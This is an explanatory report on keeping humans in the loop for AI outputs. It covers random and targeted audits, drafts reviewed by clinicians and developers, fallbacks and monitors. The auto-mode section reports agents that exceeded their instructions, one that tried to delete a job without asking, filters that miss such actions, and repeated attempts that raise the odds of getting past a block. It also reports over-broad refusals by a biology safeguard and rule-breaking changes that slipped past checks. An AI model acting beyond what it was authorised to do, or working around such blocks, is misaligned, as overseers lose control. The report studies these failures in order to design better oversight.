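The corrected estimate is right on average however biased the checker is, but a poor checker adds little precision. Suppose only 23 of the 40 outputs the checker marked as wrong were really wrong, and it missed 6 other errors. With 17 false alarms and 6 misses, it disagreed with human reviewers on 23 outputs, almost as many as the 29 actual errors. The margin would stay at about 1 point, the same as without the checker.

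A refined version gives the checker's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. In this example, the best weight is about a half, which reduces the margin to 0.8 points. Human checks alone would need a sample of about 1,650 to reach the same margin.

When there are many more machine scores than human ones, the share of human checks saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the two, according to Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the checks, and 0.3 saves only 9%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many human labels a study needs, which reduce to the usual formulas when the machine predictions are uninformative.

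Evaluating AI outputs without any human scores is risky. Gao and colleagues compared machine translation systems using scores from an AI model. The 95% ranges based on those scores alone were narrow but contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. Adding human scores for a small sample raised that to close to 95%.

According to Ameur and colleagues, a company cannot always measure a checker's error rates once and use them to correct its later verdicts, because a checker's accuracy depends on the kind of work it grades. They cite an analysis of three AI judges that graded agents on web tasks. The judges recognised 84–88% of successes when the agent took few steps but only 18–48% when it took many. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting with fixed error rates gave success rates that were off by up to 24.5 percentage points, and never ranked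 the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random human checks kept the average error for each agent below 0.3 percentage points. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend them as the default when there is money for human review.

A checker with stable error rates may still not save work, because people have to label many cases to measure those rates. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with an AI judge on text questions, and the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6. It never did so on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly all of them looks accurate even if it rarely recognises a wrong one.

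### Random against targeted review

Targeted review, which starts with the cases that look most suspicious, usually finds far more errors per check than random sampling. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) compared the two using a simple model as a stand-in for hiring software. The model was trained on census records to predict who has a high income. For each of 14,653 people, the audit changed sex, race and age group to those of the favoured group and scored the person again. Barach counted a rejected person as harmed if this change would have led to acceptance. About 130 people, or 0.9% of decisions, met that definition.

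Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest change in score found 55% of the harmed people, while reviewing a random 5% found 6%. The 1% with the largest change contained half of the harmed people, but finding 80% of them required reviewing 34% of the decisions, and finding 90% required reviewing 54%.

Targeted review doesn't show how many harmed people remain among the unreviewed decisions. The top 5% is 733 decisions and includes about 70 harmed people, and from that count alone the total could be 80 or 800. A random sample of 733 decisions might include only 7, but reviewers could then estimate a total of about 140, with a 95% range from roughly 60 to 290.

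The study's design also favours the targeted list, because Barach used the same change in score to rank the decisions and to define harm. The list can't detect unfairness that arises in other ways, such as through working hours, which correlate with sex. Reversing every decision that the change affected would have raised women's acceptance rate from 8% to only 45% of men's. The remaining gap suggests that the ranking misses much of the disparity.

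A company can use both methods, with most checks on the suspicious cases and a smaller random sample to estimate what the list misses.

### When the data change

Targeted review is least reliable when something new happens, because it ranks outputs based on past errors. If the system scores a new kind of error as normal, that error stays at the bottom of the list, where nobody reviews it.

Suppose an update raises the assistant's error rate on the company's unflagged consequential outputs from 1% to 10%. Errors among these 900 daily outputs rise from 9 to 90 a day, and the daily loss rises from $18,000 to $180,000. Staff who review only flagged outputs would not notice the change. If they also checked a random 50 of the 900 each day and caught 70% of the errors in that sample, they would go from finding about one error every three days to finding three or four a day.

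Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, studied this problem in software that detects attacks on computer networks. Such software can confidently label a new type of attack as harmless, so a review queue that starts with the least certain cases misses it. Their method ranks cases in another way, by looking for predictions that form an unusual pattern with those for connected devices or events. It then uses a small random test to decide whether to change the queue:

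1. It pairs cases that the new ranking would add to the queue with cases that it would remove.
2. People check both members of each pair, taking the pairs in random order so that the first ones are representative of the rest.
3. If the added cases contain clearly more errors, the method makes the rest of the changes. If they don't, it goes back to the original queue.

The test used about 5–7% of the review budget in the four main experiments. With the same total number of reviews, the method corrected 328 errors instead of 225 in one experiment and 1,887 instead of 1,098 in another. In a separate experiment where the new ranking was worse, the test rejected it after 66 checks. The method then corrected 1,097 errors, compared with 1,120 for the original queue. Adopting the new ranking without a test would have corrected 863.

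Tao and Jiang chose the tasks retrospectively and assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. An older ranking method, Trust Score, corrected more errors in total than their method on two of the four main tasks. They compared their method with uncertainty-based review and other rankings, but not with random review. That comparison can be calculated from their figures for one further test, in which two-thirds of the cases were a new type of attack and the software misclassified nearly all of them. With 749 reviews, the uncertainty queue corrected 407 errors and the new method 445. A random sample of 749 cases would have contained about 488 errors from the new attack alone, so both targeted queues did worse than random review would have.

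Random checks can also keep a deferral rule up to date as the data change. Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, using software that labels cells in microscope images of tissue. The mix and appearance of cells change across a slide, so a threshold that suits one region may be wrong for the next. Their method lists the plausible types for each cell, accepts the label if the list has at most one type, and otherwise leaves the cell for an expert.

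After each batch of about 500 cells, an expert labels a random 10%. If the lists leave out the true type too often, the method makes later lists longer and so accepts fewer labels. If they rarely do, it makes the lists shorter. Random selection matters because it also includes cells whose labels the software would have accepted.

With a target of 10%, the long-run share of lists that left out the true cell type stayed close to 10% in most tests, and up to 70% of cells went without expert review. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold only once, using 10 random regions, the final error rate varied widely across 200 repetitions. The method also worked when only 1% of cells were checked, but it took longer to adjust. It adjusted most slowly for rare cell types, which appear in few random checks.

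Most of the expert labels in these tests were simulated from measurements of gene activity. A smaller test with 1,374 labels from a trained annotator also gave error rates near the target.

The 10% limit applies to all cells outside the random audit, including those the software leaves for an expert, so the error rate among accepted labels can exceed 10%. Up to 13% of the accepted labels could be wrong without breaking the limit if the software accepts 70% of all cells, and up to 30% if it accepts 30%. A company that wants to limit residual risk would have to sample the accepted labels and estimate their error rate separately.

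## Draft-only generation: the system writes, a person sends

Deferral and random sampling both leave most outputs unread. Draft-only generation sends every output to a person, because a draft, such as a reply to a patient, has no effect until someone sends or applies it. Coverage, the share of outputs the system acts on alone, is zero, so even its most confident errors reach a person. How many errors get past that person depends on their catch rate.

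Draft mode makes most sense where people would otherwise write the text themselves. In the hypothetical workload, staff would have to read and send 10,000 outputs a day.

### How draft mode works

Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe a typical system, which a Dutch university hospital in Groningen tested in 2024:

1. A patient writes to the hospital through its online portal.
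2. A language model sorts the message into one of four categories, such as test results or medications. Each category has its own instructions for the reply.
3. A second model drafts a reply using those instructions, the message and selected details from the patient's record, such as allergies and future appointments.
4. The clinician sees the message and the draft, and starts the reply from either the draft or a blank page. The software doesn't let the clinician send the draft straight to the patient.

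Other kinds of work also use drafts. A programming agent can submit a pull request, a proposed code change that stays separate from the main code until someone merges it. An agent can also write a plan and wait for the user to accept or change it before starting work. In an accounts department, a system might read an invoice and fill in the supplier, bank account and amount, but an employee must authorise the payment before it is sent.

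A person who receives a draft has to finish the work and take responsibility for it, often under their own name, whereas an approval prompt only requires a yes or no to an action the system has already specified. Editing should require closer reading than clicking "yes", which may be one reason why Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions.

The difference between draft mode and an approval prompt disappears if people stop editing the drafts. An employee who authorises a prepared payment without opening the invoice is in effect answering an approval prompt, and so is a doctor who sends a draft after a quick glance.

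### Doctors who sent faulty drafts

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether doctors catch errors in drafted replies. They asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 drafts and edit them where necessary. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

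- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed any given error, and only one corrected all four. If reviewers missed errors at the two-thirds rate, about 19 of the 29 consequential errors in the invented workload would still reach customers.

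Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A doctor can shorten a draft or improve its tone without checking whether the advice is right, so requiring edits doesn't guarantee that people check.

Most of the doctors didn't notice that they were missing errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

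The simulation was small, and the patients were fictitious, so the doctors had less reason to be careful and no prior knowledge of the people they were advising. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may miss a larger share of them. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the simulation doesn't show how many were misled by them and how many would have made the same mistakes, such as missing the blood clot, when writing their own replies.

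Review can work much better when the reviewer already knows what the text should say. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review of speech-recognition notes cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians checking a transcript of their own dictation can compare it with what they remember saying, whereas doctors checking a drafted reply have to work out the right answer themselves after the draft has already suggested one.

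Omissions are common, and they are especially hard to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a pilot of software that drafts notes from recorded medical visits. Of 356 drafts, 18% left something out, 11.5% contained invented material, and about 5% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody corrected it.

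### When a draft saves time

Drafting saves work only if reading, checking and editing take less time than writing afresh. People also discard some drafts, and the time they spent reading those is lost. The average time saved per message is:

***u* × (*w* − *e*) − *r***

Here *u* is the share of drafts that people use, *w* is the time to write a message from scratch, *e* is the time to check and edit a draft, and *r* is the time to read a draft and decide whether to use it.

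Suppose a short reply takes 90 seconds to write from scratch. Reading a draft to decide whether to use it takes 15 seconds, and checking and editing it takes another 50. If staff use 20% of the drafts, they lose an average of 7 seconds per message, and they break even at 37.5%. For a long report that takes 15 minutes to write, 1 minute to read and another 8 to check and edit, they break even at about 14%. Draft mode is therefore more promising for long documents than for short replies.

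Better drafts reduce editing, but a person still has to check them. In a test with three physicians and 24 cases, *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) found that the physicians changed only about 8% of the drafted text. But they reported no significant time saving, because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify everything.

Staff can also save time by checking less. A pilot that measures minutes but not errors would count this as a success.

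### The Dartmouth analysis

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much work drafts would save at a rural American hospital system. They collected 146,000 portal conversations, each a patient's message and a clinician's reply. They trained models on 144,000 and drew their test messages from the rest.

They then compared each model's draft with a clinician's reply. A program split the clinician's reply into sentences and looked for matching content in the draft. Content missing from the draft counted as text the clinician would have to add, and draft content with no match in the reply counted as text to delete. In a test on 100 partly synthetic messages, the best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra guidance on what clinicians' replies usually cover. Its drafts would have reduced editing by 26%.

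That result is better than it sounds, because using another clinician's reply as the draft would have reduced editing by only 24%. Clinicians often answer the same message differently, and the method counts every difference in content as an edit. It probably overstates the work, because a doctor can send an acceptable draft without turning it into the reply they would have written.

The analysis is more useful for showing what drafts leave out. Questions about symptoms appeared in 2% of drafts from three small models used without any adaptation, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. Medical assessments appeared in 89% of the drafts and 34% of the replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and was worried about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require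 a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer who only corrects what the draft contains might never think to ask that.

The researchers didn't measure how long editing took, and the hospital didn't use the drafts for live messages. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, said that editing 75% of a draft may take longer than writing a new message. He guessed that doctors would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially.

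### Time saved in live hospital pilots

Live pilots have measured time directly. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises pilots by Garcia and colleagues and by Tai-Seale and colleagues. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers a New York health system, and *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covers a year-long pilot in 13 specialties. The pilots didn't all measure use the same way.

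| Pilot | Participants | Use of drafts | Effect on time |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | 52 with drafts, 70 without | Not given | Longer reading, no change in reply time |
| New York | 75 | 19% | Turnaround about 7% shorter |
| 13 specialties | 323 | 38% | 13 seconds saved on average |
| Groningen | 100 | 58% | No significant difference |

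Where drafts saved time, the savings were small. In the 13-specialty pilot, support staff saved 23 seconds per message but clinicians saved only 3. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that the New York system saved about 20 seconds per message, but that reviewing the drafts may offset this. The system also drafted replies to every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply. Drafting only for messages that need an answer would spare staff from reading many unnecessary drafts.

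In the Groningen results, when clinicians kept at least 10% of a draft's wording, they typically spent 74 seconds writing, compared with 88 seconds when they started from a blank page. But they took 53 seconds to begin, compared with 34. The median total was 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without. The 58% figure overstates how useful the drafts were, because clinicians often started from a draft and then replaced nearly all of it. They kept at least 10% of the wording in only 25% of all replies.

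Clinicians in Groningen chose when to use a draft, and probably used it for messages that suited it. They also saw the draft before choosing to start from a blank page, so the replies they wrote from scratch don't show how long the work would take without AI. Tai-Seale and colleagues' pilot had a stronger design because it randomised when doctors gained access, and it found no time saving.

Drafts may still help in other ways. In Garcia and colleagues' pilot, clinicians reported a lower task load and less exhaustion even though they weren't working faster. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found low use and inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of drafted replies, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

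Many of these pilots used GPT-4, which is now an old model. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated drafts without knowing which system wrote them. On a five-point quality scale, drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95, while those from a hospital-run system using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.39. The clinicians also expected the Gemini drafts to need less editing, but the study didn't measure editing time.

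AI drafts have saved more time on longer documents, which is consistent with the formula. Wang and Wang describe a randomised trial in which AI-drafted visit notes saved about 22 minutes of note-writing per eight hours of patient time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reviews a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted such software spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours.

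Drafts don't always save time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency department clinicians who wrote notes both with and without AI spent about 19 minutes actively editing each note either way. Drafts that save time can also contain errors. Wang and Wang cite a study in which drafts cut the time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of the 11 summaries checked for safety contained at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

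### Pull requests at a company that doubled its output

In software development, the number of AI drafts can grow faster than the number of people available to review them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The average developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers estimate that AI raised output to between 1.5 and 2.09 times its earlier level. They give a range because other changes at the company may explain part of the increase.

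The total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any review by a person other than the author | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed review and to have treated the extra pull requests much like approval prompts. By the end, about a third of pull requests were not reviewed by a second person. The developers who submitted them may have read the code, but where an agent had written most of it, any such reading was the only human check.

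This doesn't seem to be because reviewers took less care with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests in open-source AI projects were less likely to receive human review, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests it depended on who submitted the code.

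The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that human review remained effective. Developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and they may fix smaller problems with a new pull request instead. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He et al. couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old faults or new ones introduced by AI. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

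The rate of reversals may have stayed steady because the automated reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch, or because the lost human comments had rarely prevented serious faults. Faults may also be accumulating unnoticed. The study had no planted errors, so there was no catch rate to help distinguish between these explanations.

### Making drafts safer

Highlighting the passages that the system is least sure about can make people rely on the AI more, even though it should help them decide where to look. In the experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. Marking uncertain relationships between pieces of information led people to open fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the marks instead of checking for themselves. Results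 differ between tasks, however. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cites an earlier study in which highlighting reduced overreliance when people searched for information.

The marks also miss errors the model makes confidently. For *SpanUQ* (2026), people checked 2,000 passages that a program had scored by how consistently a model repeated the same claim. Of the 291 passages with high uncertainty, 78% were wrong. Of the other 1,709, 8.6% (about 147) were also wrong, so a reader who checked only the uncertain passages would have missed about 39% of the errors.

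How well marks direct a reviewer to errors also depends on what they measure. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) gives an example in which a programming assistant wrote "1" where the code needed "-1". Marks based on the model's token probabilities highlighted the function's name, which was one of many reasonable choices, while marks from a model trained to predict what programmers would edit highlighted the mistake.

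Linking each claim to its source makes checking faster, but only if people open the link. The Air Canada chatbot's reply linked to the page that contradicted it, and Moffatt still relied on the reply. A draft could instead show the relevant sentence from the source beside each claim. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) offers indirect support for this. The more obvious an explanation made the AI's mistake, the less people relied on the wrong answer. Ahuja's test on document tasks showed that links don't remove the need to check.

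If a draft leaves critical fields blank, a person has to supply the information. For example, a payment system could fill in the supplier's name but make an employee copy the amount from the invoice. This protects against errors even when the system is confident, because the field is always left blank. It also takes time, and it fails if the employee guesses. The closest evidence is about AI advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* cites research in which removing direct recommendations made people engage more with the task. Removing recommendations is a bigger change than leaving one field blank in an otherwise complete draft, so the effect may be different.

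Asking for the person's judgment before showing the draft prevents the draft from shaping it, and the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports this kind of measure. Writing a full reply first would defeat the purpose of a draft, but a doctor could first answer one question, such as whether the patient needs urgent care. The doctor has to read the message anyway, so answering would take only a few seconds. The question might have helped with the blood clot and the sick child in the doctors' simulation, though not with the misspelled medication. The 2021 experiment tested people's decisions, not their editing, so a hospital would need to try this measure with drafts before relying on it.

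A company can test any of these features by planting errors in drafts and comparing catch rates and review times with and without the feature. The share of text that people change is a poor substitute because, as Wang and Wang point out, a low edit rate may mean either that the drafts are good or that reviewers have stopped reading them carefully.

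## Fallbacks: what the system does instead of acting

Draft mode needs a person to review every output, and deferral needs one whenever the system is unsure. A fallback can work when nobody is available, because the company chose the safe behaviour in advance. In the bereavement case, the airline's assistant could have linked to the policy and said that it couldn't confirm the rules for claims made after travel.

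A fallback has three parts:

- a trigger, which is a condition the software can check, such as confidence below 70%
- a substitute behaviour, which is what the system does instead
- a way back, which is the condition for returning to normal.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes a fallback in which automated checks screen every request to the company's Fable models. If a check flags a request about virology, for instance, the system reruns it on a less capable Opus model and labels the reply. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. This fallback guards against misuse rather than wrong answers, but a fallback for uncertain outputs works the same way.

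Designers can easily neglect how a system returns from a fallback. A user who switches back to Fable may trigger the fallback again, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. A system that falls back below 70% confidence and returns at 70% could also switch back and forth when its confidence changes slightly, so engineers often set a higher threshold for returning, such as 80%.

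### Six kinds of fallback

| Fallback | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | An airline's assistant replies that it can't confirm a discount | The customer still has no answer |
| Asking for missing information | An agent told to "cancel my job" finds three similar jobs and asks which one | Someone has to be there to reply |
| Using a simpler method | A refund system applies a fixed rule, such as a full refund within 24 hours of booking | The rule covers only the cases its authors expected |
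| Taking a smaller or reversible action | A bank's system freezes a suspicious account instead of closing it | The customer can't use the account |
| Holding the current state | A drone hovers | The battery runs down |
| Stopping | A programming agent ends its session | The work stays unfinished |

The job example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In the original incident, the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without asking.

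A refusal is more useful if it helps the user find the answer elsewhere. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, calls this "constructive abstention". Microsoft's design guidance warns that a fallback can fail if it comes too late or users don't notice they are now in control.

### The Simplex architecture

The strongest form of fallback comes from control engineering. Engineers originally developed the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A controller is the software that decides what a machine does next. Simplex uses two of them, plus a monitor:

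1. A capable controller, such as a neural network that nobody can fully verify, proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the machine safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. Once the machine has recovered, the monitor gives control back to the capable controller.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) gives emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples of what the simple controller might do. The controller has to be predictable enough for engineers to prove that it keeps the machine safe under stated conditions, but it doesn't have to finish the job.

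If the monitor allows only actions that the simple controller can recover from, recovery stays possible after every step, whatever the capable controller proposes. To guarantee this, engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the monitor.

This works only if the machine has a known safe state and the monitor switches early enough to reach it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car covers another 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to brake once an obstacle is within 42 metres. If it waits until 30 metres, a crash is still more than a second away, but the car would hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second even with the brakes on. On a wet road that halved the braking, the car would need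 80 metres to stop.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect of switching to a fallback too late in simulated driving. One monitor predicted only whether the next action would cause an immediate crash, and ended the run if so. Cars with this monitor crashed least, but they reached their goal no more often than cars without it, and a real car has no equivalent of ending the run. Adding a recovery controller hardly helped, because the monitor switched too late for it to work. In a separate test, the better of two recovery controllers reached the goal in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way.

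Pandya and colleagues then trained a monitor and a recovery controller together, and this combination reached the goal most often. It still didn't offer a Simplex-style guarantee, because the monitor detected only 56% of the actions its own fallback could not recover from.

A monitor also protects only against the dangers it checks for. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) gave simulated cars faulty commands, such as an instruction to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex fallback that checked for collisions detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44% of their missions, the same as with no safeguard. A monitor that checked whether the car was already breaking the mission's rules detected faults in 41% of runs, but the completion rate stayed at 44% because the monitor often acted too late. A monitor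 that predicted the consequences of each command raised the completion rate to 73%.

### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the safe state is called a minimal risk condition, which means the vehicle has come to a stable stop because it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that defines levels of driving automation. A Level 3 system can ask a person to take over, but a Level 4 vehicle has to be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

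A "minimal risk" stop still carries some risk. A car is usually safer stopping on the hard shoulder than in a traffic lane, but it may not be able to reach the shoulder. During the San Francisco power cut, stopped Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles. Developers therefore have to decide where a vehicle should stop as well as when.

### Why language tasks rarely offer the same guarantee

A chatbot usually has no safe state to fall back on, as a self-driving car does when it parks. If a customer has to rebook a flight tonight, a wrong answer and no answer can both leave them stranded. There may also be no time to intervene, because a wrong email can do harm as soon as someone reads it.

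Defining what the monitor should check is also hard. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, used a second model to check an AI system's replies in small talk, autism therapy at home and behavioural support in schools, but they don't claim a formal guarantee. A rule such as "do not escalate conflict" is difficult to turn into a software test, and the system has to infer the user's state of mind from the conversation. Harm can also build up over many replies that each look acceptable.

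Some digital tasks come closer to meeting both conditions. In one of Pandya and colleagues' tests, a shopping agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. This task met both conditions, since a cart under budget is a clear safe state and the agent could calculate when it was running out of removals. Their guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. A payment that hasn't left the bank and a code change that programmers can undo are also in known safe states.

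### Owners, deadlines and defaults

When a fallback involves a person, someone has to decide beforehand what happens if that person doesn't respond. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract" for high-risk work that specifies, before an agent starts, who is accountable, who owns the safe fallback, what credentials a reviewer needs and how quickly the reviewer must respond. It also limits the reviewer's queue, so assigning someone who has no time to respond doesn't satisfy the contract.

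Suppose an agent is preparing an order for medication:

1. The patient's medication list is out of date, so the agent has to refresh it before going on.
2. The order needs approval from a qualified clinician before a deadline.
3. If no clinician can respond in time, the agent holds the order or stops. It never treats silence as approval.
4. If the order or the patient's information changes after the clinician approves it, the approval lapses.

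The owner matters most at the third step, because holding an order doesn't treat the patient. Somebody still has to find another clinician or arrange other care.

If the deadline passes, the system should hold an output only when releasing it would cost more on average than holding it. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong and *L* is the loss from an error. Holding costs *H*, the harm from leaving the person without a decision. In the invented workload, releasing a flagged consequential output costs 0.20 × $2,000 = $400 on average, while releasing a flagged routine one costs 0.20 × $20 = $4. If an unanswered customer costs the company $10, it should hold the refund decision and release the reply about order status. *H* usually grows with time, so a company should also limit how long it holds an output.

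The evidence for these contracts is thin. In Zabolotnii's fullest test, which used 24 synthetic episodes with 72 attempted actions, the contract agreed with two AI judges every time, but so did an ordinary program with the same features. None of the attempts was put on hold for lack of an available reviewer, so the test didn't cover missed deadlines. Only a few hand-written scenarios did.

The contract also can't respond to problems its checks miss. When another company's model wrote 79 changes meant to break the rules, the checks let 35 through. Of those, 16 were violations the checks were designed to catch, and the rest were outside their scope.

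### How Claude Code's auto mode falls back

In auto mode, the system reads files and edits files within the project without a check, partly because users can review the edits through version control. A fast filter screens riskier actions, and if it flags one, a slower check assesses whether the user authorised it.

In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. The two stages together missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions.

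After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not try to get around the block. It can also ask the user. A wrongful block therefore usually leads to one more attempt rather than ending a long task.

Under this design, each new attempt is another chance for a dangerous action to get through. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one would pass 43% of the time. Auto mode therefore returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Three wrongful blocks in a row would be very rare if they were independent, so such a run suggests that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the check keeps making the same mistake. The limit of twenty covers an agent that mixes blocked actions with allowed ones.

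According to Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, an unofficial guide, the user can resume auto mode by approving the action in the prompt. If no user is present, the software ends the process instead.

### When a fallback relies on the review it replaced

Auto mode's last resort is to show users approval prompts, even though Anthropic introduced it partly because people approve too many prompts without reading them. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, people approved about 85% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked, and users might do the same when auto mode falls back to prompts.

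Users may do better than the testers, who saw the dangerous command among many ordinary ones. A prompt that appears only after repeated blocks is unusual, which gives users a reason to be suspicious. But a user who chose auto mode to avoid interruptions might approve the prompt just to get the agent moving again. The experiment didn't test this situation.

The same weakness affects any fallback to a person. If the system falls back because the review queue is full, sending the case to a reviewer makes the queue longer. A person who rarely does the task may also be out of practice when the system hands it over, as Bainbridge warned. A company can use people in earlier fallbacks, but the last one should work without them.

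### What declining costs in useful answers

The most common objection to fallbacks is that refusing also does harm. Zabolotnii lists delayed care, denied service and downtime among the possible results. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its biology check blocked almost every biology question, including some about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a narrower trigger cut these fallbacks by about 85%. Users still received an answer from a weaker model, so the broad trigger did them less harm than a plain refusal would have.

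Researchers can measure what is lost when a language model withholds answers by counting how many of those answers were right. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small models and three sets of factual questions. About 41% of the withheld answers were right when the models' token probabilities determined which to withhold, versus 15% with semantic entropy, which compares repeated answers. The share of questions answered was the same, so semantic entropy saved useful answers by better identifying which ones to withhold.

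Declining doesn't make the remaining answers reliable either. The table shows results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, using semantic entropy. The last column is for a version that Zhang and colleagues trained further, solely to improve its accuracy.

| Question set | Share answered | Wrong among those answered | Wrong after accuracy training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 22% | 18% |
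| Natural Questions | 51% | 46% | 43% |
| PopQA | 20% | 33% | 23% |

On PopQA, the original model declined to answer four out of five questions and still got a third of the rest wrong. A company with such a model needs to improve the model's answers more than it needs a stricter rule for when the model declines.

Some developers train a model to decide when to decline a question. Zhang and colleagues found that one such method, TruthRL, was no better than semantic entropy at identifying which questions to decline. Its advantage came from better answers. It was also hard to adjust, because retraining it with different rewards for declining changed the share of answered questions by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine cases. A company that uses a separate confidence threshold can change that share at any time.

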